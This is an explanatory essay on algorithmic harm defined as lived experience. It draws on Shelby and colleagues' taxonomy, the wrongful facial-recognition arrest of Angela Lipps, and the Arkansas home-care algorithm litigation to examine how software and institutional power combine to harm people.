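# Algorithmic harm as lived experience: the definition, its link to power, and what counts as an adequate response

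## What is meant by calling algorithmic harm a "lived experience"?

Algorithmic harm is the harm that people suffer when organisations use software to rank, score, classify or make decisions about them. The term covers events as different as a refused mortgage, a wrongful arrest and a voice assistant that cannot understand its owner's accent, and researchers disagree about what unites them. Some locate the harm in the software, as a measurable error or bias. Others locate it in damaged interests or violated rights. A widely used definition, which the sociologist Renee Shelby and ten co-authors published in 2023, locates it in the adverse "lived experience" of the people an organisation uses the system on.

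The case of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother of five from Tennessee, illustrates what such an experience can involve. In July 2025 police arrested her outside her home while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. A suspect in a series of bank thefts around Fargo, North Dakota, had used a fake ID, and when an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo searched for the face on it, facial recognition software returned Lipps's social-media photo as a potential lead. A Fargo detective then requested a warrant. Lipps had never been to North Dakota. She spent about six months in custody and got out on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home, her car and other belongings. Most of these details come from the complaint in her $10 million federal lawsuit, as ABC News reported in *Grandmother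 falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The city has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

The software was only one part of what happened to her. An algorithmic system is software that ranks, scores, classifies, decides or generates, together with the people, rules and institutions that put it to use. In this case the system included the investigator who ran the search, the detective who acted on the result, and the rules the two police departments had, or lacked, for treating a match as evidence. Deployment is the use of such a system on real people, as opposed to its design, training or testing. Researchers call an outcome sociotechnical when technical components and social arrangements produce it jointly, so neither alone explains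 it. The false match could not have put her in jail by itself, but without it the detective would have had little reason to look at a woman in Tennessee.

The operator is the organisation that can change, continue or stop the use of a system. For example, in March 2026 Fargo's police chief issued a temporary order that, among other things, barred his department from using facial recognition from other police departments. He apologised for any effect on the community's trust, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still active, as MPR News reported in *Fargo-Moorhead News* (2026). Affected people are those who use a system or are subject to its outputs but have no direct control over it. Lipps never used the software and had no say in whether anyone searched for a face like hers.

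Lived experience is what a person undergoes and what it is like for them, as they know it from their own position. In Lipps's case, it includes harms that an accuracy figure for the matching software would not measure. She lost a car, which anyone could establish from records. By her own account, she also spent months afraid that a court would convict her of someone else's crimes, passed her birthday in jail, and went without her medications and dentures. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that her suit describes continuing trauma, anxiety and distrust. According to A&E Crime + Investigation, she lists further losses on a fundraising page, including her dog, health insurance and Social Security income.

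### The definition, clause by clause

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) define harms from algorithmic systems as the "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation". The definition is in the opening sentence of the final version of *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, which they presented at a conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES). They add that these harms occur through the "interplay of technical system components and societal power dynamics", which is a claim about causes. Someone could accept that algorithmic harm is a kind of experience and still doubt that power always helps produce it.

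The word "adverse" sets no minimum severity. Shelby and colleagues' list of harms includes both frustration and bother at a device that fails to recognise who one is and suicidal despair after a loan app has shamed a borrower in front of friends and relatives. An experience can also be adverse without anyone having acted wrongly. If a bank's model lawfully and accurately refuses a loan to an applicant who could not have repaid it, and the refusal crushes the applicant, that is algorithmic harm on a literal reading of the definition. Many readers will think this too broad. Shelby and colleagues seem not to want to go so far either, since they mention the inconvenience of exercising a right to move or delete one's data as a negative effect that a focus on harm can miss. But inconvenience is surely an adverse experience, and they offer no test for distinguishing it from the bother of a bad voice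 assistant, which they do list as a harm.

Calling algorithmic harm a "lived experience" means that it has to occur in somebody's life. Shelby and colleagues cite research on speech recognition that found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. As the definition is worded, that gap becomes a harm only when people have to repeat themselves, flatten their accent or give up on the service. A risk that never materialises is not a harm either, nor is a biased model that nobody runs. The definition does not settle whether lived experience covers only what people feel or also what happens to them without their knowledge. A jobseeker who loses an interview to a hidden score and never hears of it has been harmed only on the broader reading.

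The phrase "resulting from a system's deployment and operation" covers harm from a system that works exactly as its designers intended, because it refers to operation rather than malfunction. This differs from the taxonomies of system failure that Shelby and colleagues review, which they find useful for examining how a particular technology goes wrong but often of limited help in anticipating "who or what is harmed". The phrase also allows for long causal chains. Quoting earlier work, they write that harms can "travel through social systems" such as judicial decisions. In the West Fargo case, the chain that began with the match included a detective, a warrant, two jails and a $100,000 bond. It is less clear how far along such a chain the harm can still be attributed to the system. Lipps's months in the Tennessee jail overlapped with proceedings over alleged probation violations from an earlier,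 unrelated matter, and the definition contains no rule for dividing those months between causes.

Read literally, the same clause leaves out whatever happens before deployment, including the work of people who label training data, the use of someone's photographs without consent to build a dataset, and the electricity that training consumes. But the paper's examples include all three, and one version of its table describes societal harms as adverse effects of the "development or use" of algorithmic systems. The list of harms is therefore wider than the definition that introduces it, so anyone applying both has to choose between them.

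The definition's causal thesis is that harm arises from the "interplay" of components and power. Shelby and colleagues cite Ben Green and Salomé Viljoen, who in 2020 criticised computer scientists for focusing on the formal properties of algorithms at the expense of their social effects. The thesis is easy to believe in the Lipps case. She could not pay the bond, and her housing costs continued while she was in jail; her lawyer told A&E Crime + Investigation that "people of lesser means get lesser justice". But if a corrupted file causes a navigation app to send a driver into a flooded road, the driver has had an adverse lived experience as a result of a deployed system, which satisfies the definition. It is much less obvious whether "societal power dynamics" contributed. One may reply that power determined who got to test the app and who had to rely on it, but if power can always be found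 somewhere in the background, the thesis risks explaining very little.

### Where the phrase comes from

"Lived experience" already had more than one meaning when computer scientists adopted the term. The oldest comes from philosophy. In the late nineteenth century, Wilhelm Dilthey used the German word *Erlebnis* for experience as a person lives through it, in contrast to observations that anyone might check. Phenomenology, the school that Edmund Husserl founded, turned this into a method of describing how a thing appears to someone before explaining what causes it. French writers then applied the idea to social position. Simone de Beauvoir gave the second volume of *The Second Sex* (1949) the subtitle *L'expérience vécue*, "lived experience", and Frantz Fanon used the same words in a chapter title of *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952). In that chapter, he describes what it did to him when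 a frightened white child pointed him out as a Negro. Fanon is writing about what it is like to be classified by others, which makes his work more relevant to the literature on algorithmic harm than its date suggests.

From the 1980s onwards, feminist standpoint theorists such as Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins argued that what people can know depends partly on their position in society, and that those at the bottom of an arrangement can often see how it works better than those who benefit from it. A domestic worker, for example, has to understand the household that employs her, while her employers can get by without understanding her. Shelby and colleagues make the link to this tradition themselves. Standpoint theorists usually add that people achieve a standpoint by reflecting together on their situation, and that experience alone is not enough. Looser uses of "lived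 experience" tend to leave out this qualification.

In social policy the phrase acquired a practical meaning. Health services, charities and governments speak of "people with lived experience" of homelessness, mental illness or prison, and treat that experience as a qualification when recruiting for advisory boards, research teams and inspection visits. The reasoning is that people who have been through a service should help shape it, an idea disability activists put into the slogan "nothing about us without us".

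Someone can accept one of these uses without accepting the others. Describing what a wrongful arrest was like for the person arrested does not imply that she understands the system better than its operator, or that she should have a vote on its future. The definition by Shelby and colleagues commits its users only to the descriptive claim that such experiences exist and are the harm. Historians and philosophers have also warned against treating experience as foundational. Joan Scott argued in "The Evidence of Experience" (1991) that people understand what happens to them through categories they get from their society, so a report of experience itself needs explaining. For example, someone who thinks an automated system rejected her because of a personal failing has had an experience, but her own account of it would leave out the system.

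### Three versions of one sentence

The paper's three versions (a first preprint from October 2022, a revision from February 2023 and the AIES paper) do not all define harm the same way. In the first and final versions, adverse lived experiences are themselves the harms. In the February revision, Shelby and colleagues instead consider how adverse lived experiences "can result in" sociotechnical harms.

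This small change of wording affects what an operator can dispute. If the experience is the harm, an operator who concedes that Lipps was terrified in jail has conceded that she suffered harm, and can dispute only whether the system caused it. If experiences merely *can* result in harm, the operator can concede the terror and still deny that it resulted in harm. Harm would then be something further, perhaps lasting illness or a lost livelihood, and somebody would have to decide when an experience or its effects are bad enough to qualify. The February revision does not specify what that further thing would be.

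If harm and experience are identical, harm without experience is impossible by definition, and critics can point to people who never find out what a system did to them. The looser wording allows for harms that affect people in other ways. It also better fits some of the items the paper lists, such as contaminated water or damaged buildings, which are hard to describe as experiences.

The revision also uses "experience" oddly. A few lines below the sentence about what experiences can result in, Shelby and colleagues write that marginalised communities disproportionately *experience* harms, and they count the inequitable distribution of resources and disparate performance across identity groups among "such experiences". These are patterns in a population, which no single person feels, so "experience" here must mean something like "undergo". This gives some support to the wider reading, on which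 the jobseeker who never hears about her hidden score has still had something happen to her. Read this way, the identity in the final version restricts the notion of harm less than it first appears to, though the restriction is severe if "experience" means feeling.

The AIES version is the latest and the one presented at a conference, so it is reasonable to treat its wording as the definition. People who quote the paper should still check which version they have, because a reader could fairly take Shelby and colleagues' February text to mean that experience causes harm and their final text to mean that experience constitutes harm.

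### How the paper was made, and for whom

The definition opens a paper that mainly presents a taxonomy. Shelby and colleagues, nine of whom listed an affiliation with Google, wanted to give practitioners who assess products for possible harms a shared vocabulary, suitable for a reader "with minimal knowledge of harms". They conducted a scoping review, a literature survey that maps how a field uses its concepts rather than measuring an effect. Between February and July 2022 they searched the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a large index of computing research, for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", "data harm" and "representational harm", and found 85 articles after removing duplicates. They found 125 more by following citations and searching the output of NGOs and professional bodies. They then excluded 38 that did not meet their criteria or had no full text available, leaving 172 sources.

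Two researchers then read every source independently and recorded how it described or defined harm. The team sorted these descriptions into themes, merged duplicates ("physical injury" went into "physical harm") and named each cluster after its most frequently cited term. They repeated the clustering three times. They found strong agreement in the literature on three categories: representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm. The other two, interpersonal and social system harm, emerged only as the team collated its findings, so they rest more on the researchers' judgement.

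| Category | What it covers | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces the subordination of social groups | Ads containing the word "arrest" appear more often beside searches for Black-identifying first names than for white-identifying ones |
| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups | Systems wrongly deny people of colour welfare benefits, kidney transplants or mortgages |
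| Quality of service | A system fails disproportionately for some groups | A user changes the way they talk so that a voice assistant will understand them |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self and agency | A loan app messages a borrower's friends and family about the debt, and the borrower loses friends and a job |
| Social system | Systems have adverse effects on knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Bots give a false impression of mass agreement and spread disinformation |

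The categories classify effects rather than incidents, so one incident can fall into several. Shelby and colleagues list wrongful arrest under harms to the legal system, which belong to the social system category. Lipps's fear would count as an emotional harm, which they class as interpersonal. Her lost income looks like economic loss, which they class as allocative, but it fits less well because they define allocative harm by reference to historically marginalised groups and illustrate it mainly with race, gender, disability and sexuality, while her lawyer explained what happened to her in terms of money. Three of the five categories depend on group membership in this way, but the opening definition requires only that a person has an adverse experience. A random error that ruined someone's year would therefore meet the definition but be hard to place in a category.

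The paper's evidence about lived experience is also indirect. Many of its examples are quotations from affected people, such as a user who could not stop maternity advertisements after a miscarriage. These are often its most telling material, but they come from interviews that other researchers had conducted and published. To check the draft taxonomy, four of the paper's authors met with product and programme managers, software engineers, researchers on product policy, and a group of ethicists and social scientists from April to September 2022. They found these participants through their own networks. The participants were sensible people to ask whether a taxonomy would fit into a company's workflow, but none took part as affected people. The paper is therefore a synthesis of how computing researchers describe lived experiences of harm.

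Shelby and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their sources are mostly academic papers and reports in English, the literature favours Western perspectives, and what communities have said through their own advocacy is largely missing. They say this gap affects "what experiences become legible as harm". This limit is more serious for a definition based on experience than for one based on, say, error rates, because the experiences nobody has written up in English go uncounted and also had no chance to shape the categories. They propose research led by users and communities as a remedy, and they expect the taxonomy to change as a result. They warn against treating it as a final list or using it alone to quantify how harmful a system is, and they decline to give normative guidance on how to evaluate or control the harms it names.

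Later researchers have used both the paper's categories and its definition. In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why operators abandon algorithmic systems, Johnson and colleagues sorted their cases into the same five categories and their sub-types, but extended quality-of-service harm to cover systems that are dysfunctional for everybody. In the same year, Alicia DeVrio and colleagues started from harm as affected people live it and catalogued what those people do in response. Both papers go beyond the aim of Shelby and colleagues, who set out to provide a vocabulary for anticipating harm before a product's launch.

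## How do technical parts and social power combine to cause harm?

Shelby and colleagues claim that technical components and power jointly produce harm, but the paper they cite for this makes a more limited argument. In *Algorithmic Realism*, Green and Viljoen (2020) argue that well-meaning computer scientists keep building systems that hurt people because their field trains them to reason about algorithms in a way that hides the social causes of harm. They explain little about how power works in any particular case, so the causal claim needs an example traced from the first policy decision to the last appeal.

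### What formal reasoning leaves out

Green and Viljoen call the field's dominant way of thinking "algorithmic formalism". To write an algorithm, someone has to state its inputs, outputs and goal in mathematical terms, and a formalist treats that statement as the whole problem. Green and Viljoen accept that formal methods are necessary for work such as forecasting the weather and managing a water supply, and that formalising a question often makes it clearer. They object when people apply a formal method in a social setting where its assumptions fail and don't notice what it leaves out. Green and Viljoen divide formalism into three orientations: objectivity, internalism and universalism.

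A designer who aims at objectivity sees the algorithm as a neutral tool and thinks it improper to take political positions. But someone has to choose the algorithm's goal, and such a designer will usually accept the one set by existing policy. For example, predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur. If its designer adopts the police's definition of crime and their view of how to deal with it, the designer has sided with that policy while appearing to stay out of politics. This hides the social cause, which is the choice of goal and the people who made it.

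Internalism means judging an algorithm only in algorithmic terms, such as efficiency and accuracy, and treating everything else as fixed. Green and Viljoen quote a paper on predicting reoffending that describes the rate of reoffending as a constraint, "one that we have no direct control over". A government could change that rate by spending on housing or drug treatment, but a model that treats the rate as constant leaves out that option. Internalism also hides how people will react. Planners long relied on traffic models in which more road capacity reduced congestion, but motorists responded to the faster roads by driving more.

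Universalism, the belief that algorithms suit every kind of problem, hides the option of not using one. It also promotes the values that algorithms handle well at the expense of others. For example, small talk between city staff and residents is inefficient, but Green and Viljoen cite research suggesting that it can help a city provide fair services and win trust.

Green and Viljoen think that adding measures of fairness to the model, which they call "formalist incorporation", helps only up to a point. Their example is a paper about an algorithm that officials dropped after families resisted it. The paper responded that the families' concerns "can be modeled as objectives within our general formulation". Even if they can, that doesn't address whether the families should have had a say in the formulation.

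The proposed alternative, "algorithmic realism," borrows from American law. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on working hours because it interfered with the freedom to make contracts. Critics who became known as legal realists replied that judges should look at what such freedom amounted to for a worker with no bargaining power. Under algorithmic realism, computer scientists would similarly be open about their political commitments, treat social conditions as changeable, and find out whether a setting calls for an algorithm at all. One of its two proponents had tried this as a data scientist for a city ambulance service that wanted faster response times. The obvious product was a better dispatch algorithm, but the data showed that crews were spending much of their time on people whose real problems were homelessness, mental illness or addiction. The service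 created a unit to connect those people to social services and didn't build the algorithm.

This is a good example, but only one, and Green and Viljoen do not compare formalist projects with realist ones. They make a strong case that formal evaluation can miss social causes of harm, but it is harder to say whether formalist thinking produces much of the harm. They also concede that realism may do little directly about algorithms that serve discriminatory policies or exploitative businesses. In a later essay, *Algorithmic Imaginaries*, Green argues more sharply that reformers expect algorithms to solve problems that no algorithm could solve, yet rarely use them to do more than adjust how officials make an existing decision.

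Green's book *Algorithmic Realism* (2026), which MIT Press scheduled for release in October, is meant to turn the argument into a working method. The publisher describes it as a step-by-step guide to an expanded "data science workflow". In an earlier talk with the same title, Green explained that the work starts before anyone has a dataset, with diagnosing the problem and considering strategies for reform, and continues after launch, with measuring the effects and reducing any harm. In the talk, Green also replaced legal realism as the main inspiration with pragmatism, the American philosophical tradition that judges ideas by what happens when people act on them, and replaced political neutrality with "political agonism", the view that conflict is a normal part of politics. On Green's view, unlike the older one, a team that builds an accurate model hasn't done its job if people have no workable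 way to appeal against the results.

### Power over others and power to act

Power, which none of this defines, can mean at least two things. Power-over is the ability to make others act in a certain way or accept an outcome, and power-to is the ability to act for oneself. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the classic formulation of power-over in 1957, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Steven Lukes later objected that this overlooks people who get their way by keeping a question off the agenda. His objection is close to Green and Viljoen's worry about goals that nobody debates.

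Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, used to receive 56 hours of state-funded home care a week. An aide got her out of bed, made her meals and helped her back to bed. The state had power over her because it set her hours, and those hours gave her the power to live in her own house and go to church. In 2016 the state cut her hours to 32, although her condition had not improved.

Power-over does not always hurt people. The same authority had given Dobbs the maximum for years. It becomes dangerous when it combines with a bad decision and the person affected has little power to resist. Someone who can see that a score is wrong, contest it before it takes effect and pay for an aide in the meantime might lose a few afternoons to a mistake that would put someone else in hospital.

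### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Dobbs's care came from ARChoices, a programme that pays for help at home so that people with physical disabilities and frail older people can stay out of nursing homes. It is part of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. In January 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of help each person got and began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. To see how software and power combined, one can ask who chose the algorithm's target, how facts about a person's life were turned into inputs, who gave the score its authority, who could see the reasons, who had to prove what, and who could leave or appeal.

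Federal and state officials each helped set the target. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, which runs the programme, the federal Medicaid agency approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an "objective tool". RUGs sorts people into 23 groups by the care they are likely to need, but it does not determine how much care the state should pay for. State officials decided that by assigning a number of hours to each group. *ARChoices*, a 2017 handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that fought the cuts, reports that officials later admitted in court documents that they had lost the data behind those numbers. People like Dobbs therefore received a decision about money presented as a finding about their bodies.

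A nurse supplied the inputs by asking more than 280 questions, many with answers on a scale from 0 for independent to 6 for totally dependent. Only about 60 of the items affected the hours. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the litigation, found that for some people, scoring a three instead of a four on one of a handful of items could mean dozens fewer hours a month. One assessor recorded that a client had no foot problems because the client was an amputee. The state's software vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people wrong results, mostly too few hours. It had also installed a version of the algorithm that ignored problems related to diabetes, which disadvantaged about 19% of beneficiaries. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who started developing this family of tools, calculated that figure but denies that using the version was an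 error.

The score had authority because officials took authority away from everyone else. Before 2016, a nurse who thought the questionnaire had missed something could allot more hours, but under RUGs she could not. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that when lawyers suggested going back to nurses' judgement, the federal agency replied that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". This fits Green and Viljoen's account of objectivity well, although here the preference for objectivity was a condition of funding from the federal government, which paid 70 cents of every dollar spent on the programme. Their focus on how computer scientists think fits less well, because Fries, who designed the tool, had seen the danger. He says he advises states to exempt people already receiving care or reduce their hours gradually, and to leave staff some room to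 adjust the results. Arkansas was free to ignore this advice, and he says it did.

Hardly anyone could see the reasons for a cut. The algorithm was about 16 pages long. The official in charge of the programme and his senior staff testified that they did not understand it, could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. De Liban recalls nurses telling clients that the computer had made the cuts.

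The burden of proof fell on the people whose hours the state had cut. Legal Aid advised them to show the hearing officer what they would have to go without, and to bring medical records and doctors' statements. If the department's letter had not explained the cut, Legal Aid suggested they read out the sentence "I do not know what I must prove". Anyone who appealed within ten days was supposed to keep their hours until the hearing, but those who lost owed the state for the care they had received in the meantime. By De Liban's count, at one point nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won, and most of those nine were Legal Aid clients who argued on procedural grounds.

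Leaving the programme meant relying on unpaid relatives, going without help or moving into a nursing home. The department estimated that the average total cost of serving someone in an institution was $50,100 a year, against $18,170 for someone in ARChoices. The state would therefore also lose if people left, but this doesn't seem to have given them leverage, presumably because they wanted to stay at home more than the department wanted to save money on any one of them.

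A departmental review in May 2016 found that 47% of beneficiaries, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the side of the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes people lying in their own waste, developing bed sores because nobody turned them, and missing medical appointments. Other beneficiaries gained hours, but the department produced no figures for how large the gains or losses were.

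### What the courts decided, and who received money

Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, sued the department's director in federal court in 2016. During the trial, Fries agreed to work through her assessment by hand. After a break, the state's lawyer told the judge that the department had used the wrong calculation and would restore her hours. The judge ruled that the department could not reduce her benefits until it sent a notice that adequately explained why. Jacobs died eleven days later at 90, according to Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. She had lost her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards for its decisions, according to the docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016).

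Seven other beneficiaries sued in state court in January 2017, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using RUGs for anybody until it had adopted the rule properly, because it had failed to give the public adequate notice of the change (Associated Press, 2018). The federal judge had likewise objected to what the state told Jacobs, and neither judge decided whether the hours were enough to live on.

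The money came from a later case about a different algorithm. In January 2019 the state replaced RUGs with the Arkansas Independent Assessment (ARIA), in which a contractor's nurse asks the questions and an algorithm sorts people into tiers of eligibility. Under ARIA, the department removed Ginger Elder from the programme and reduced the hours of Jacquelyn Dearmore and a man named Taylor. All three appealed immediately and asked to keep their care in the meantime, which they had a constitutional right to do, but the department cut it anyway. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) reports that for several months they skipped meals and baths, fell while trying to do things alone and missed vital medical treatment. Legal Aid had warned the department about this failure at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019.

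The state settled in 2023 for $460,000, with $120,000 going to each of the three plaintiffs and $100,000 to Legal Aid (Albarado, 2023, *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials*). The department also agreed to improve its notices and appeals for all of the roughly 11,000 people then in the programme, but no other beneficiary received money. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, about 30 people had lost care despite appealing in time. The thousands who lost hours under RUGs were not part of the case. States are generally immune from paying for benefits they wrongly withheld, so the three sued officials personally, which is possible only if an official has violated a clearly established right. Here that was the right to keep one's care during an appeal, and cutting the care would have been just as unlawful if a nurse, rather than an algorithm,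 had set the hours.

### The same algorithm under different rules

One way to find out how much of the harm came from the algorithm is to imagine keeping it the same and changing the rules around it. The Arkansas litigation partly did this in practice.

If the state had explained each cut before making it, that might well have been enough for Jacobs. Her hours were wrong because of a mistake that the tool's designer found as soon as someone asked him to check. She would have needed an explanation she could follow, showing which answers had changed and what difference they made. The coding of cerebral palsy affected hundreds of people, so such explanations would probably have exposed the pattern within months.

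They would not have helped people whose low hours followed correctly from the state's own settings. Dobbs got her hours back for a while after the federal ruling. Then the department rewrote its notices to comply, resumed using the algorithm and cut her hours again. The reasons for the cut were now explained better, but she would still spend more of the day without help. Explanations give people power to contest errors, but they are much less useful when the policy itself is to provide too little help.

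Keeping benefits in place during an appeal works differently because it protects people before anyone has established who is right. In July 2016 the federal judge declined to stop the department from using the assessment tool but ordered it not to reduce Jacobs's benefits while her case was pending, so she kept her care as the assessments continued (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016).

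The same protection would have spared the three plaintiffs in the ARIA case an estimated 500 hours of lost care. Elder had been getting about 30 hours a week and lost all of them for nine weeks. Dearmore went from 143 hours a month to 103 for three months, and Taylor from 137 to 86.75 for a little under three. They would have received all of those hours if the department had followed the law, with no change to the algorithm. The figures for each plaintiff come from their complaint, which *Elder v. Putnam* (2021) summarises. In that order, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas refused to dismiss the case.

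According to the complaint, the department's computers would reduce benefits no later than the tenth day after a notice unless staff in several divisions had entered information by hand to prevent it. This took at least three working days, and nobody checked that every division had done its part. A programmer could have set the opposite default, so that care continued until somebody entered the result of a hearing. The default was both technical and social, because it was part of a computer system and it made recipients lose benefits when the department was late.

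Another limit of continued benefits is that they protect only people who appeal. Many did not, and some officials suggested in internal emails that anyone who had missed the chance to appeal had waived their rights, even though the department itself had not known about the coding error. The prospect of having to repay the benefits if they lost must also have deterred some people from appealing. A state could remove that deterrent without changing the software by not asking for the money back.

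### Reading welfare weights off a decision

The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe have tried to make the link between algorithms and power mathematically precise. Their paper "Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making" (2021) starts from the usual idea that a fair algorithm treats people of equal "merit" equally. Merit here means whatever the operator is trying to maximise, such as the likelihood that a borrower will repay. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarises their objection, which is that algorithms that are fair in this sense can reinforce existing inequalities rather than challenge them. For example, if years of poverty have made someone less likely to repay, a lender can refuse them a loan and leave them poorer while still being fair by this standard.

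Kasy and Abebe propose looking at two other things: what the algorithm does to inequality, and whose welfare one would have to care about for its decisions to make sense. For the second, one observes the allocation and works out how much each person's welfare must have counted, whereas an ordinary optimisation problem starts with those weights and works out the best allocation.

Suppose an operator has a single block of care hours to give. A would gain 2 units of welfare from it and B would gain 3. Let *a* be the weight on A's welfare and *b* the weight on B's. Giving the hours to A produces a weighted gain of 2*a*, and giving them to B produces 3*b*. Choosing A is therefore optimal only if

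2*a* ≥ 3*b*, or equivalently *a*/*b* ≥ 1.5.

An operator who chooses A is acting as if A's welfare counts at least one and a half times as much as B's. This is a lower bound, since a ratio of 2 or 200 would also explain the choice. More choices narrow the range. If the operator also chooses C over A, even though C would gain only 1, then C's welfare must count at least twice as much as A's and so at least three times as much as B's. When blocks of care differ in cost, the comparison uses the gain per dollar.

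*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) applies a related method to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that gave priority to indigenous households, among others. The analysis finds that the programme implicitly placed less weight on the welfare of indigenous households than on that of others. Their priority alone might suggest a high weight, but they also benefited more than other households, and the analysis allows for this.

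Such weights show whom a system serves in practice, whatever its operator says about it, but they don't show who holds power or whether anybody intended the result. The miscoding of cerebral palsy would appear in the calculation as a low weight on people with cerebral palsy, although as far as anyone knows it was a mistake. An official who weighted everyone equally but allowed no appeals would still have complete power over the people in the programme. Better letters from Arkansas would have given people more power to respond without changing the weights.

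The method also needs an estimate of how much each person would gain, in units comparable between people. Arkansas could not have supplied one. The department told a court that it did not regularly keep statistics even on how many people had lost hours. This kind of audit is impossible when an operator doesn't record how its decisions affect people.

### Could the claim about power be wrong?

The example of the driver and the flooded road suggests the obvious objection, that "power" is too vague for anyone to refute the causal thesis. To be informative, the thesis must rule something out.

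Failures that hurt powerful people are some evidence against the view that algorithmic harm always depends on social power. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $440 million in under an hour, after its staff made a mistake while installing new trading software. Nobody with power over Knight had imposed the software on it. The firm ran the software itself, had expert staff, and could switch its own systems off. Bad code and a careless installation seem to have been enough to cause the loss, and adding that the power of financial markets was in the background would be too vague to help explain it.

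Power is more useful for explaining what happened next. Investors put $400 million into Knight within days, while Elder, who had lost the help she needed to get through a day, waited two months. This suggests a weaker, testable version of the thesis: given the same technical error, people who are less able to see it, contest it or go elsewhere will lose more and for longer. The evidence from Arkansas is consistent with this. Dearmore got her hours back after the department received notice of her lawsuit, and the complaint alleges that the department failed to continue care for at least 30 people until their lawyers contacted it. But people who never found a lawyer are largely missing from the record, so nobody can say whether their care came back or how much longer they waited.

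Several researchers have used "power" in a more specific sense. Milagros Miceli, Julian Posada and Tianling Yang ask in the title of a 2022 paper why people talk about bias when they mean power. The paper is about the workers who label the data that machine-learning systems learn from. When labels are bad, Miceli and colleagues think one should examine the clients who write the instructions and the conditions under which workers must follow them, rather than suspect the workers' prejudices and train them better. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), an earlier study based on fieldwork at two labelling companies, found that classifications mostly came from people above the labellers. This empirical claim could have turned out false, since replacing the workers would change the labels if their bias were the main cause, but not if the instructions were.

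Ali Alkhatib's "To Live in Their Utopia" (2021) focuses on whether people can escape an algorithm's decisions. Alkhatib argues that every algorithm works from a simplified picture of the world, and that most such pictures are harmless because people can ignore them. They produce absurd outcomes when an institution acts on them and the people who don't fit have no alternative. For example, a questionnaire with no sensible entry for an amputee's feet matters little until it determines how much help the amputee will get. This implies that a badly flawed system should do little lasting damage if people can easily leave it.

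In "Power and AI", a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, the philosopher Seth Lazar answers the charge of vagueness by defining power over others, roughly, as the ability to significantly affect their interests, options, or beliefs and desires. He then separates what power is for, how it is exercised, and who holds it, and argues that each needs its own justification. In the Arkansas case, rationing a limited budget for care is a legitimate aim, and an elected state government is a plausible body to pursue it. The department's worst failing was in how it exercised its power, because it imposed cuts that it could not explain and that took effect before anyone had heard an appeal. Lazar's definition helps to judge power where it exists, but it does not make power a cause of every harm, so it does not solve the Knight Capital problem.

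The algorithm added to the harm done by the department's power, even if the department broke the law by cutting care during appeals and would have done so with nurses in charge. According to the plaintiffs, officials had predicted that the switch to ARIA would reduce services and lead to many appeals, and the department received 497 of them in 2019. A weak appeals process that might have coped with scattered cuts by individual nurses had to handle hundreds of appeals at once. Algorithms let an operator change its treatment of thousands of people at the same time, and any weakness in the surrounding institution then affects all of them.

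A more decisive test would compare places that use similar tools under different rules. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that Nebraska has adopted an assessment tool that, by the state's count, allowed more than 700 people to access services, while hundreds of others lost benefits and then their appeals. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* links the tool to the same family as Arkansas's. Nicholas Bessey, one of the people affected, is asking the court to require an objective assessment process that complies with state law and due process, not a return to nurses' discretion. He, at least, objects to a formal procedure that people cannot effectively challenge, rather than to formal procedures in general.

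## How does this definition differ from other definitions of harm?

Tammy Dobbs lost 24 hours of home care a week when Arkansas began using its algorithm. Most definitions of harm would count this as a harm, but for different reasons. On the lived-experience definition, the harm is what she went through in the hours when nobody was there to help. On the definition most common in philosophy, it is the loss of something she had a stake in, however she felt about it. Other writers would first ask how she would have fared without the algorithm, whether the state treated her unjustly, or how many other people lost care in the same way. These approaches often lead to the same conclusion about whether someone was harmed, but not always.

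No definition of harm is generally accepted. The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded in 2012 that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved concepts should replace it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern quote this conclusion in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) before proposing their own definition.

### A setback to interests

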